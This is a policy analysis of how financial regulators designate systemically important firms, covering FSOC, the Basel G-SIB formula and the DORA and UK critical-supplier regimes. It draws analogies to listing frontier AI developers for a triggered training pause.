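After a firm is designated, the Federal Reserve still has to write the prudential standards it must meet, such as rules on capital and liquidity, and must take account of differences between companies. It issued tailored standards for GE Capital in 2015, two years after designation. It proposed standards for the insurers in 2016 but never finished them, although it did examine the companies in the meantime. If an AI authority listed developers before writing its pause rule, it could end up with a list that doesn't require any of them to pause.

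### The 2012 screening

FSOC could not examine every financial company in depth, so in April 2012 it adopted a three-stage screening process. A company passed Stage 1 if it had at least $50 billion in total consolidated assets and met at least one of five other thresholds:

- $30 billion in outstanding credit default swaps, which pay out if the company defaults
- $3.5 billion in derivative liabilities
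- $20 billion in total debt
- assets worth at least 15 times its equity
- short-term debt equal to at least 10% of its assets

In Stage 2, FSOC's staff analysed these companies using information from public sources and other regulators. In Stage 3, they asked the company itself for information, and FSOC then decided whether to propose a designation.

Even if a company exceeded these thresholds, with $60 billion in assets and $25 billion in debt for example, FSOC still had to show that its distress could threaten the financial system. FSOC could also review companies below the thresholds. In the EU, by contrast, meeting the thresholds creates a presumption that the company can try to rebut.

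FSOC dropped its numerical thresholds in 2019 and declined to restore them in 2023, when some commenters asked it to. It argued that uniform thresholds do not fit companies as different as insurers and fund managers, and become obsolete as businesses change. The European Commission faces the same problem with its training-compute threshold, but has kept the number and can update it.

### Four companies on the list

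| Company | Designated | Left the list | How it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG, an insurer | July 2013 | September 2017 | FSOC rescinded the designation by six votes to three |
| GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric | July 2013 | June 2016 | FSOC rescinded after the company had shrunk by more than half |
| Prudential Financial, an insurer | September 2013 | October 2018 | FSOC rescinded after a new analysis |
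| MetLife, an insurer | December 2014 | March 2016 | A federal court struck the designation down |

FSOC gave similar reasons in all four cases. Each company was very large and owed money to, or did business with, many other big financial firms. If one had got into trouble, its creditors or customers might have demanded their money at once, forcing it to sell assets quickly and pushing down prices for others who held them. In GE Capital's case, FSOC also worried about the company's reliance on short-term borrowing and about the businesses that depended on its loans.

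GE Capital left the list by changing its business. In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of the unit, keep the parts that financed its own industrial products, and seek removal of the designation. GE Capital applied on 31 March 2016, and FSOC rescinded the designation less than three months later. FSOC found that the company had cut its total assets by more than half, moved away from short-term funding and reduced its ties to large financial firms. GE Capital also no longer owned a US bank or lent to American consumers and small businesses.

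The loans passed to new owners. Wells Fargo, a bank the Federal Reserve already supervised, bought much of the commercial lending, and investors such as the private equity firm Blackstone and a Canadian pension fund manager bought other parts. FSOC could accept this because it was concerned about one very large company with fragile funding. An AI developer could also get off a list by selling its computers and transferring its research staff to a competitor, but the ability to build a dangerous model would then move to the buyer. An AI authority would have to check who the buyer was before removing the seller from the list.

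The case for removing AIG's designation was more mixed. AIG had sold or wound down most of the trading businesses that caused its near-collapse in 2008, and it had less debt than when FSOC designated it, but three members still voted against the removal.

Prudential's assets grew from about $709 billion at the end of 2012 to about $832 billion at the end of 2017. FSOC rescinded its designation after reassessing how policyholders would behave in a crisis, how far asset sales would move markets, and how well state insurance regulators could supervise the group. These were reasonable questions. But the Trump administration had taken office since the designation, and because the law set no numerical threshold, a new majority could reach a different conclusion about much the same company.

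### The MetLife ruling

MetLife was the only company to sue. FSOC had told it in July 2013 that it was in Stage 3 and held its final vote 17 months later. In March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington ordered FSOC to rescind the designation.

She found that FSOC had broken with its own 2012 guidance without explaining why. The guidance treated a company's vulnerability to financial distress as part of the analysis, but FSOC had assumed that MetLife was in distress and considered only the consequences. The guidance also set a test of significant damage to the wider economy, but FSOC had added up other firms' potential losses without properly estimating their actual losses.

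She also held that FSOC should have considered what designation would cost MetLife. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2015, in *Michigan v. EPA*, that an agency told to act when "appropriate" must normally consider cost, and the last item on section 113's list uses the same word. She added that heavy costs might make MetLife more vulnerable to distress.

On her reading, FSOC therefore had to follow its guidance or justify a change, assess how vulnerable the company was, estimate the losses, and weigh the cost. The government appealed, but the two sides dropped the case in January 2018, under the Trump administration, before the appeals court ruled. The district court's decision does not bind other judges, but it remains the only ruling on a section 113 designation, so any company that FSOC designated without a cost analysis would cite it.

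### Guidance that changes with the administration

Much of the later argument has been over FSOC's guidance on how it intends to use section 113. FSOC replaced the 2012 guidance in December 2019, under President Trump, and replaced that version in November 2023, under President Biden. In March 2026, during Trump's second term, it proposed to bring back most of the 2019 version.

| Guidance | Cost-benefit analysis | Activities or companies first | Chance to fix a risk before designation |
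|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Not required | No fixed order | No formal step |
| 2019 | Required | Activities first | FSOC shares information that may help the company reduce the risk |
| 2023 | Not required | No fixed order | Company may reduce the risk, but FSOC gives no advice and does not wait |
| 2026 proposal | Required | Activities first | FSOC suggests remedies and generally expects action within 180 days |

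An activities-based approach addresses a risky practice wherever it occurs, usually through the firms' existing regulators. Under the 2019 guidance, FSOC would consider a single company only if that approach had failed or could not work, and only "in rare instances". Under the later proposal, FSOC would first look across the financial system for products or practices that could cause serious harm, then ask the relevant regulators to act.

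In 2023 FSOC called the 2019 conditions "inappropriate" hurdles. It argued that it should not have to wait for other regulators before responding to a threat, and that nobody can usefully estimate the benefits of preventing a rare crisis. It also warned that publishing an estimate of a company's chance of distress could start a run on it. Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary, cited estimates that a designation under the 2019 guidance could take six years.

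FSOC's 2026 proposal (Federal Register, 2026) would restore the cost-benefit analysis and the assessment of how likely a company is to become distressed. FSOC would designate a company only if the expected benefits justified the costs to the company and the economy. The proposal would also make the definition of a threat stricter. The 2023 definition required only that events could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy, while the new one requires "severe damage" to the economy. *Back to the Future* (2026), a note by the law firm Debevoise, concluded that the proposal would "lengthen and narrow" the path to designation.

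The proposal's main drawback, which FSOC acknowledges in its economic analysis, is that starting with activities and weighing costs may delay its response to a threat that it could handle better by designating a company. The proposal does not change FSOC's emergency power, which limits this risk, at least if FSOC has the votes to use it.

The 180-day step is the main new idea. In 2023 FSOC refused to let a company delay designation by promising changes it had not completed. Under the proposal, FSOC would tell the company or its regulators after a preliminary review what they could do about the risk, and would designate the company only if they did not do enough. If an AI authority copied this step and told Larkfield, the invented developer in the earlier examples, that its models were easy to steal, Larkfield could stay off the list by improving its security within 180 days. That would be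 a good outcome if the list existed to impose security rules, but a poor one if it were used for a triggered pause, because Larkfield could go on training while its listed competitors stopped.

### Is the 2026 text final?

FSOC did not appear to have adopted its proposed guidance by early December 2026, so the 2023 version still applies. FSOC announced in September 2025 that it would review the guidance, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2025), and discussed possible changes that December. Its members voted unanimously on 25 March 2026 to publish the proposal, the U.S. Treasury (2026) reported, and the comment period closed on 14 May.

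At the July meeting, Treasury staff summarised the comments and FSOC said it would "continue to work toward finalizing the guidance", according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). The Treasury's account of the next meeting, on 29 September, does not mention the guidance and lists votes only on the budget and the minutes. Newsroom America republished that account as *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience and Regulatory Reform* (2026).

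The House of Representatives passed the FSOC Improvement Act in February 2026, according to InvestmentNews. The bill would make designating a company a last resort, but it would need the Senate's approval and the president's signature to become law. A statute would last longer than guidance, which each administration has so far been able to rewrite in under a year.

### What the inspectors general found

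In July 2026 the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight, whose members oversee the financial regulators, published its *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies*. The inspectors general had set out in March 2024 to judge whether the 2023 guidance was good enough to deal with threats to financial stability. They reached no conclusion because they expected the proposed revisions to change the designation process materially.

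The auditors did raise one concern, that the committee supporting FSOC's designation decisions did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter requires it to meet every quarter. FSOC explained that it had not selected any company for designation during that time and that other committees were watching for risks. In a questionnaire, the member agencies told the auditors that FSOC could do its job under section 113 without these meetings. That is fairly weak evidence, since the agencies were assessing a council that their own heads sit on.

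The auditors suggested changing the charter so that the committee has to meet only when a company is under in-depth review. This would end the breach, but the committee would have little practice if FSOC suddenly needed it. An AI authority monitoring five to ten developers would face the same problem and need to keep its staff up to date between cases.

### Regulation by threat

FSOC has designated only four companies in more than a decade. In *Regulation by Threat* (2017), law professors Daniel Schwarcz and David Zaring argued that the power has most of its effect through the threat of designation, so a small number of designations doesn't mean it has failed. The threat gives nonbank companies a reason to avoid becoming dangerous. It also gives other regulators a reason to deal with risks themselves, since FSOC might otherwise bring in the Federal Reserve.

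GE Capital's retreat fits the first part of this argument, although General Electric also had commercial reasons, since investors valued its industrial business more highly than its lending. MetLife announced in January 2016, while still on the list, that it would separate much of its US retail business. Its chief executive said that the extra rules for SIFIs would put that business at a competitive disadvantage. Money market funds, which many savers treat like bank accounts, are an example of pressure on regulators. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) dropped a plan to reform these funds for lack of votes. FSOC then began the process of formally recommending reforms, and the SEC adopted new rules in 2014. This is only indirect evidence that the threat of designation works, because FSOC relied mainly on its power to make recommendations.

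The threat of designation works only if companies believe it. In its 2019 guidance, FSOC said that it expected to designate companies only in rare instances, and in March 2026 every voting member supported a return to that approach. SEC chair Paul Atkins had gone further in December 2025, calling nonbank designation "misguided from the start" (SEC, 2025). He feared that it would become "a weapon for an activist Council to push an arbitrary agenda".

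His complaint is about the downside of the power Schwarcz and Zaring describe. If FSOC can change a company's behaviour without making a decision, it can also abuse that power without making one. MetLife could sue because FSOC had designated it, but a company that sells a business to avoid designation has no decision to challenge, so no judge reviews whether FSOC's concerns were justified. The 180-day step in the 2026 proposal would make some of this pressure public, because FSOC would have to name the risk and the remedy, but the company would still have nothing to challenge in court.

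The threat of listing might lead an AI developer to improve its security, much as GE Capital changed its funding, but it could not make an unlisted developer stop when a pause is triggered.

### Winners and losers

Critics object that designation distorts competition. Designated companies pay for extra capital, staff and examinations, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) describes the concern that undesignated companies could keep selling the same products without these costs. FSOC also warns in its proposal that market shares could shift for reasons unrelated to efficiency or quality. Some critics feared that designation would instead give SIFIs an advantage, because investors would see the list as a promise of rescue and lend to them more cheaply.

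Prudential and MetLife, the two largest US life insurers, provide something close to a natural test of how designation affects a firm when its main rival is not designated. Both were on the list until a federal court removed MetLife in March 2016. Prudential stayed on for another two and a half years, although FSOC had designated both for much the same reasons. This was unfair to Prudential, but it is hard to know how much it hurt the company because the Federal Reserve never finished the standards for insurers.

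A triggered pause would distort competition far more, since Prudential could at least go on selling insurance.

FSOC prefers to regulate an activity for every firm that engages in it, arguing that this also keeps risk from moving to firms with lighter rules. This approach requires regulators with authority over all the firms involved, which finance mostly has. The 2019 guidance made an exception for threats from products or practices outside any financial regulator's authority. Frontier AI development in the United States is close to that situation, since no single federal regulator supervises developers as the SEC supervises fund managers. Even by the reasoning of FSOC's critics, then, the case for designating companies would be better in AI than in finance.

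Supporters of the power also point out that Congress created it because the companies that did so much damage in 2007–09 included large, heavily indebted firms that no regulator supervised as a whole. FSOC argued in 2023 that it must be able to respond to the next such firm. An activities-based rule takes time to write and covers only practices already recognised as dangerous. AIG's trouble came from one unit's bets on mortgage securities, and few regulators saw the danger in time. A council that can designate a company can act on what it knows about that company before it has worked out a rule for the whole industry.

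## The yearly list of global systemically important banks

FSOC had to make a separate case for designating each company. International regulators instead apply a formula to the world's largest banks every year, and each November the Financial Stability Board (FSB) publishes the resulting list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs).

### Who does what

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, through which central banks and bank supervisors agree on common standards, writes the method for scoring banks. Banks supply the figures, and national authorities validate them (Basel Committee, 2025). The Committee then calculates the scores and makes recommendations. The FSB and the national authorities make the final decision in consultation with the Committee.

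The G20 governments created the FSB in 2009, after the financial crisis, and it published its first bank list in November 2011. It has no legal power over any bank. Its members apply four sets of requirements to the banks on the list, according to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025):

- a higher capital buffer, which rises with the bank's score
- a minimum amount of capital and debt that can absorb losses if the bank fails
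- plans for winding down the whole group, which senior regulators review
- stricter supervision of risk management, data and internal controls

The yearly cycle is slow. The 2026 list uses figures from the end of 2025. The Committee and national supervisors check the data from June to August, the Committee usually approves the results in October, and the FSB published the list on 25 November 2026. A bank whose buffer requirement rose has until 1 January 2028 to comply, two years after the date of the balance sheet used to assess it. A lower requirement takes effect immediately, unless the national authority decides to delay it.

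### The formula

The method, which the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out, scores each banking group as a whole, including its subsidiaries. It has five categories, each worth 20% of the score:

- **Size** is the bank's total exposures, a broad measure of what it has lent, invested and promised.
- **Cross-border activity** covers its claims and liabilities outside its home country.
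- **Interconnectedness** covers what it lends to and borrows from other financial firms, and the securities it has issued.
- **Substitutability** covers services that customers would struggle to replace: safekeeping of securities (custody), payments, underwriting and trading.
- **Complexity** covers privately negotiated derivatives, securities held for trading or available for sale, and "Level 3" assets, which have no observable market price and which the bank therefore values with its own estimates.

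For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's figure by the total for a sample of large banks and multiplies by 10,000. A bank with 3% of the total therefore scores 300 basis points. The sample consists of the 75 largest banks, any other bank on the previous year's list, and banks that national supervisors add.

The example below uses an invented bank, Norvane, and assumes it is in the sample. The totals are the real ones for the end of 2024, from the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* page. All amounts are in billions of euros.

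| Category | Indicator | Weight | Sample total | Norvane | Norvane's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 20% | 112,282 | 1,350 | 120.2 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims | 10% | 26,525 | 400 | 150.8 |
| | Liabilities | 10% | 21,778 | 350 | 160.7 |
| Interconnectedness | Assets within the financial system | 6.67% | 11,305 | 150 | 132.7 |
| | Liabilities within the financial system | 6.67% | 11,117 | 160 | 143.9 |
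| | Securities outstanding | 6.67% | 20,204 | 240 | 118.8 |
| Substitutability | Assets under custody | 6.67% | 227,864 | 2,500 | 109.7 |
| | Payments | 6.67% | 3,448,906 | 30,000 | 87.0 |
| | Underwriting | 3.33% | 9,105 | 100 | 109.8 |
| | Trading volume | 3.33% | 493,546 | 4,935 | 100.0 |
| Complexity | Derivatives, by face value | 6.67% | 715,872 | 12,000 | 167.6 |
| | Level 3 assets | 6.67% | 756 | 10 | 132.3 |
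| | Trading and available-for-sale securities | 6.67% | 4,445 | 70 | 157.5 |

The Committee publishes separate totals for trading in bonds and in shares. The table adds them together, which makes no difference here because Norvane has 1% of each.

Norvane's category scores are 120.2 for size, 155.8 for cross-border activity, 131.8 for interconnectedness, 100.5 for substitutability and 152.5 for complexity. Their average is 132.2, which the Committee rounds to 132. The cut-off is 130, so Norvane is on the list.

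The score also determines how much extra capital the bank needs. The Committee sorts listed banks into "buckets" 100 points wide. The first runs from 130 to 229 and requires extra capital equal to 1% of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. The next three buckets require 1.5%, 2% and 2.5%, and the fifth requires 3.5%. The extra capital must be common equity, which is mainly shareholders' money and retained profits. If Norvane were in the first bucket and had €500 billion of risk-weighted assets, it would need €5 billion in extra equity.

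In 2013 the Committee capped the substitutability category at 500 points because it was affecting the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody more than intended. Suppose Norvane bought a huge custody business, its substitutability score rose to 800, and nothing else changed. Its overall score would be 272 without the cap, which is in the second bucket, but 212 with it, which is in the first. The rules required the Committee to look for a way to remove the cap at its next review, but the cap was still in the published method in late 2026.

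Because each score is a share of a total, a bank that hasn't changed can move up or down the list when other banks shrink or grow. The cut-off has stayed at 130 since the end of 2012, while the sample's total exposures have risen from €66 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112 trillion at the end of 2024, partly because the Committee started counting insurance subsidiaries. A fixed threshold in euros would have included more banks every year. The AI Act's fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has the same problem, and a score based on each developer's share of the industry's computing would avoid it. Such a score would also help in a triggered pause, since developers that all stopped together would keep the same shares relative to each other. But every developer would have to report honestly, because if one hid half its computers, every other developer's share would be too high.

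### When supervisors may override the formula

Supervisors can move a bank to a different bucket, or add a bank that scored below 130. The Committee's rules reserve this for exceptional cases, which it expects to be rare. The evidence must be documented and verifiable but need not be quantitative. For example, a major restructuring might not show up in last year's figures.

The argument must be about how much damage the bank's failure would do. Supervisors may not consider how likely the bank is to fail, or how well its home country could handle the failure. FSOC lost the MetLife case partly because it had assumed that the company was in distress without asking how likely that was. The Basel method makes the same assumption about every bank, but does so openly and on principle. The Swiss bank Credit Suisse was on the list when it collapsed in March 2023 and UBS took it over, but its score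 was not designed to predict the collapse and had not done so.

The rules also guard against supervisors favouring their own banks. A home supervisor needs a stronger justification to propose a lower requirement than a higher one, and the reverse is true for foreign supervisors. Any proposal must make a material difference to the bank's treatment. A dispute over whether Norvane scored 150 or 160 would be pointless because both scores are in the same bucket.

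The Committee does not appear to publish how often supervisors have used this power. Outsiders can look for cases by comparing each bank's published score with its bucket, since a mismatch means that judgement affected the bank's placement.

The clearest known use of the Committee's judgement power is a standing adjustment for banks in the EU's banking union, where one authority supervises the largest banks of the member countries. These banks' business in each other's countries counts as cross-border, although supervision there is largely shared. In May 2022 the Committee agreed to calculate a second score for them, which gives them 66% of the reduction they would get if that business counted as domestic. For example, a bank that scores 236 but would score 206 under domestic treatment gets a second score of about 216, which moves it from the second bucket to the first. The adjustment can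 change a bank's bucket but cannot take it off the list. Because it applies every year to a whole group of banks, it is closer to an amendment of the formula than to an exceptional use of judgement.

### What a bank can do if it disagrees

A bank has no right to a hearing before the FSB, receives no draft decision to respond to and cannot appeal. It can correct its data during the summer checks, try to persuade its home supervisor to propose an adjustment, or lower its score by shrinking. The Committee publishes the cut-off, the totals and every sampled bank's figures, partly so that banks can see how their decisions would affect their scores.

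The bank's home country makes the formal decision. The French supervisor notified BNP Paribas of its status and of the buffer it must hold from 2028, according to Boursorama's *BNP Paribas maintenu sur la liste G-SIB de l'ACPR* (2026). The Banco de España did the same for Santander on 2 December 2026. A bank that wanted to sue would have to challenge the national decision under national law. Because the rest of the process is arithmetic, it would have little to contest unless the authority had made a data error or used its judgement.

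In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification as a global systemically important BHC* requires a bank holding company to calculate its own score by the end of each year. The company is a G-SIB if the score is 130 or more. Because this designation doesn't depend on the FSB's list, a US bank would still be a G-SIB if the FSB stopped publishing it.

National law can also change how much extra capital a listed bank must hold. The Federal Reserve sets the buffers for US banks and calculates a second score that takes account of short-term borrowing. Six US banks face higher surcharges at home than under the Basel method, and the gap is the widest on record, although Federal Reserve reforms could narrow it (Walker, 2026, *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*). In Spain, the list currently adds nothing to Santander's capital buffer because only the higher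 of two buffers applies, and the bank's 1% buffer as a global institution is lower than its 1.25% buffer for 2027 as an important Spanish bank.

Some proposals for AI would create a similar international body. The bank list shows that such a body can work without a treaty, and the list includes banks from both the United States and China. But each country has to put the list into effect itself, and there is time for this because banks have more than a year to raise the capital. In a triggered pause, developers would have to stop at about the same time in every country, so the national rules would have to be in force before the pause was triggered.

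### The 2026 list

The 2026 list has the same 29 banks as the 2025 list. Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026) gives the full allocation.

| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) |
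| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | Bank of Communications, Bank of New York Mellon, BPCE, Deutsche Bank, ING, Mizuho, Morgan Stanley, MUFG, Royal Bank of Canada, Santander, Société Générale, Standard Chartered, State Street, Sumitomo Mitsui, Toronto Dominion, Wells Fargo |

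Regulators keep the top bucket empty on purpose, as a deterrent. If a bank ever reached it, they would add another above it.

Only two banks changed bucket. BNP Paribas moved up from the second to the third, and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down from the second to the first. According to the FSB, changes in the banks' own activity explain most of the movement in scores, and complexity had the largest effect.

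The list's membership has not changed since 2023, when the FSB added Bank of Communications and removed Credit Suisse and UniCredit, according to *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (Gandel, 2026). Banks still move between buckets. Bank of America went down a bucket in 2024 and back up in 2025, when ICBC also moved up and Deutsche Bank moved down.

Santander's score shows how a bank can qualify mainly through its foreign business. OKDIARIO's *Banco Santander gana más peso en la banca mundial* (2026) reports an overall score of 208, up from 203 a year earlier. Cross-border activity scored 493, while size scored only 178 and complexity 166. The other two categories must average about 100. Foreign business supplied nearly half of the total, and a much larger bank with little foreign business might not be on the list.

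A bank leaves the list when its score drops below 130, unless supervisors decide otherwise. The list has no waiting period like the Digital Services Act's full year, so a bank can leave one November and return the next.

### Trimming the balance sheet in December

Most of the figures in the formula come from the last day of the bank's financial year. A bank near a threshold can therefore lower its score by reducing some of its business in late December and building it up again in January, a practice regulators call window dressing.

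Norvane could do this with derivatives. If it cancelled a quarter of its contracts or let them expire before 31 December, their face value would fall from €12 trillion to €9 trillion. Its complexity score would drop from 152.5 to 138.7 and its overall score from 132 to 129. Norvane would be off the list and would save €5 billion in equity, although its business had been the same for most of the year.

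Business may fall at the end of December because banks are managing their scores, because markets are quiet over the holidays, or because some countries charge bank taxes on year-end balance sheets. One way to separate these causes is to compare the same banks across quarters. US banks report their indicators every three months, and Federal Reserve economists Berry, Khan and Rezende used those reports in a 2020 note on how US G-SIBs lower their surcharges. They found that the banks cut the face value of their derivatives in the fourth quarter, the quarter used for their scores.

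FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reports that the Committee's own research also found window dressing by G-SIBs. The Committee attributes about half of the year-end contractions it observed to the practice, with the largest adjustments in derivatives. A regulator who treated every year-end contraction as manipulation would therefore be wrong about half the time.

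According to A-Team Insight, the Committee has warned that window dressing also risks disrupting financial markets, since customers may find it harder to borrow or trade when several of the largest banks cut back their activity in the same week.

In 2024 the Committee proposed that banks report averages over the year for most indicators. If Norvane cut its derivatives by a quarter for only the last two weeks of December, its average for the year would fall by about 1% and its score would still round to 132. To get off the list, it would have to stay smaller for most of the year, in which case the lower score would be fair. The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments against window dressing on 16 October 2026, along with a consultation on the rest of the method.

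More frequent data reporting burdens banks that may be far from qualifying for the list. Banks with exposures above €200 billion must already publish their indicators, even if they are outside the scored sample. Raising that threshold to €350 billion would spare 24 banks from this requirement, or about 60% of those outside the sample that must now publish, according to Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*.

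AI developers could also adjust their figures to avoid designation. A company just over a yearly spending threshold could delay a large payment for computers from December to January. The AI Act's count of cumulative computation is harder to adjust this way.

### The insurer list that ended

The FSB also used to list global systemically important insurers. The first list, in July 2013, had nine insurers, including AIG, MetLife and Prudential Financial, the three that FSOC designated in the United States. The FSB published its last list in November 2016, suspended the listing at the start of 2020 and ended it in December 2022. The capital surcharge that regulators had planned for listed insurers never took effect.

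The main reason was that the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which sets standards for insurance much as the Basel Committee does for banks, came to think that the larger risk was many insurers doing the same thing. Depositors can empty a bank in days, but most insurance customers cannot demand their money at once, and an insurer in trouble can often be wound down over years. If many insurers held similar bonds and had to sell them together, however, the damage could be serious even if none was big enough for a list.

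In 2019 the IAIS adopted its Holistic Framework to deal with this. Supervisors monitor individual insurers and the sector every year, and apply stronger measures to insurers or activities that need them. The IAIS also checks whether countries have implemented the framework. When the FSB dropped its list of insurers, it said it would rely on this work, but it kept the right to say publicly that a particular insurer was systemically important.

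A smaller list with a narrower purpose has since replaced part of the old one. The FSB now publishes the names of insurers that must have plans for an orderly failure, according to its *2025 List of Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* (2025) page. It has also consulted on how national authorities should decide which insurers need these plans. National authorities choose the insurers without a worldwide score.

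The insurers' case supports FSOC's critics, who argue for regulating activities first. But insurance supervisors already had authority over every insurer they stopped listing, so they could drop the list and keep supervising the firms. Most AI developers have no such supervisor.

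## Technology suppliers named as critical to finance

Financial regulators have also begun to designate companies outside finance. Banks and insurers rent computing from a few cloud providers and buy payment software and market data from a few specialists, so one supplier's failure can cut off a service to many of them at once. No bank can solve this alone, because even careful banks may all choose the same provider for its reliability.

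The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, has monitored the risk from financial firms' reliance on outside technology providers since 2017. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) quotes the committee's 2021 conclusion that growing reliance on a few cloud and other providers "could increase financial stability risks" unless regulators oversaw those providers more directly. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, about 29% of which came from failures at outside providers, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Two-thirds of all the incidents caused little or no disruption, so these figures are better evidence of dependence on outside providers than of danger to the financial system.

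### How the EU chooses suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, sets rules for how financial firms manage their technology risks. Article 31 also lets the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, jointly designate "critical ICT third-party service providers" (ICT stands for information and communication technology). They act on the recommendation of their Oversight Forum, a committee set up for this work, according to Springlex's *Article 31 Designation of critical ICT third-party service providers*.

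The ESAs learn about suppliers from the suppliers' customers. Every financial firm covered by DORA must keep a register of its contracts for digital services, including those that do not support a critical function. In 2025 the firms sent these registers to their national regulators, who passed them to the ESAs, according to Linklaters' *DORA designating critical ICT third party service providers*. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the Commission relies mainly on developers to report their own models. Suppliers appear on the DORA registers even if they report nothing themselves, but only if they have financial customers.

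Article 31 sets four criteria:

- how badly a large-scale failure at the supplier would affect financial services, given the number of financial firms it serves and the value of their assets
- how important those firms are, including how many of them are systemically important banks
- how far the firms rely on the supplier for critical or important functions, whether directly or through a subcontractor
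- how hard the supplier would be to replace, including the cost and risk of moving data elsewhere

The ESAs apply these criteria in two steps. They first use minimum thresholds to narrow the field to suppliers whose services support critical functions, according to GRIP's *DORA regulation outlining process for identifying critical ICT third parties published*. They then assess the remaining suppliers more closely, without presuming that passing the thresholds makes a supplier critical. The process resembles FSOC's 2012 screening of nonbank companies, though the ESAs start with much better data.

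The ESAs count the services of a corporate group together, so a supplier cannot avoid designation by spreading its contracts among subsidiaries. The law excludes some suppliers from designation, including those that serve only their own group and those whose customers all operate in a single member state.

A supplier that the ESAs consider critical receives a notice and has six weeks to send a reasoned statement. The Lead Overseer, the authority handling its case, must consider the statement and may ask for more information (Springlex (2022)). Article 31 does not limit what the supplier can argue, so it can dispute the data, the importance of its service or the difficulty of replacing it.

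The ESAs must publish the list and update it every year. Article 31 has no separate procedure for removal, so a supplier presumably leaves the list when a yearly assessment no longer finds it critical. Once designated, a supplier must tell its financial customers about the designation and pay annual oversight fees. Financial firms may keep using a designated supplier based outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months, according to The Art of Service's *DORA Art. 31*.

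A supplier that is not on the list can apply to join it, giving its reasons, and the ESAs have six months to decide. A supplier may want to join because designation can help it win customers. ECO's *T-Systems reforça a sua posição como fornecedor de tecnologia* (2026) reported that the German company T-Systems presented the designation of its parent, Deutsche Telekom, as strengthening its own position as a technology supplier to finance. Companies would probably not volunteer for a list that could one day oblige them to stop work.

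### The first EU list

The ESAs published their first list, of 19 companies, on 18 November 2025, ten months after DORA began to apply (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025).

| Main business | Companies |
|---|---|
| Cloud and software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| IT services and consulting | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
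| Data centres and telecoms | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, InterXion (part of Digital Realty), Orange |
| Financial data and technology | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk |

Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) noted that some providers that arguably qualify are missing from the list. The Basel Committee publishes scores for banks, but the ESAs do not appear to have published any for providers, so outsiders cannot tell how close the missing companies came to being designated.

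The ESAs were due to publish their yearly update around November 2026 but did not appear to have done so by early December. ECO still gave the number as 19 in September, and Libnanews' *Banks*, a 20 November article on the European Central Bank's plans to review banks' dependence on cloud services, mentions only the 2025 list.

Several of the American companies appear on the list through their European subsidiaries. Risk managers doubted how far the list reaches the parent companies in the United States (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*). The doubt would be greater for an AI developer. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier examples, sold its chat assistant in Europe through an Irish subsidiary and trained its models in Texas. A regulator that designated the Irish subsidiary would have authority over the part of Larkfield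 that signs contracts, but not over its engineers and computers.

### The UK regime

Britain created a similar power in 2023 by amending the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Under section 312L, the Treasury may designate a supplier as a critical third party only if it considers that a failure or disruption in the supplier's services to financial firms "could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system." The Treasury must consider how material the services are to essential activities, and how many and what types of financial firms use them. The law sets no numerical thresholds. The reference to confidence widens the test, since a weekend outage of card payments might alarm the public without bringing any bank close to failure.

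Three regulators normally recommend suppliers to the Treasury for designation: the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate and can act without a recommendation. If it sees merit in a case, it writes to the supplier, which usually has three months to make formal representations. The Treasury expects to decide within about three months after that.

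The Treasury then designates the supplier through regulations, which Parliament neither debates nor approves. A supplier that disagreed would presumably have to seek judicial review. That case would be harder to win than MetLife's was in the United States, because the test depends on the Treasury's opinion.

The Treasury generally removes a supplier only after the regulators, who review the list regularly, recommend it. Removal follows much the same procedure as designation but can be quicker if everyone agrees.

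The regulators' rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, as MLex's *UK 'critical third parties' regime to mark one year with no firms* reported. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026, according to the government's press release *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The four suppliers are European or British subsidiaries of the American companies Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

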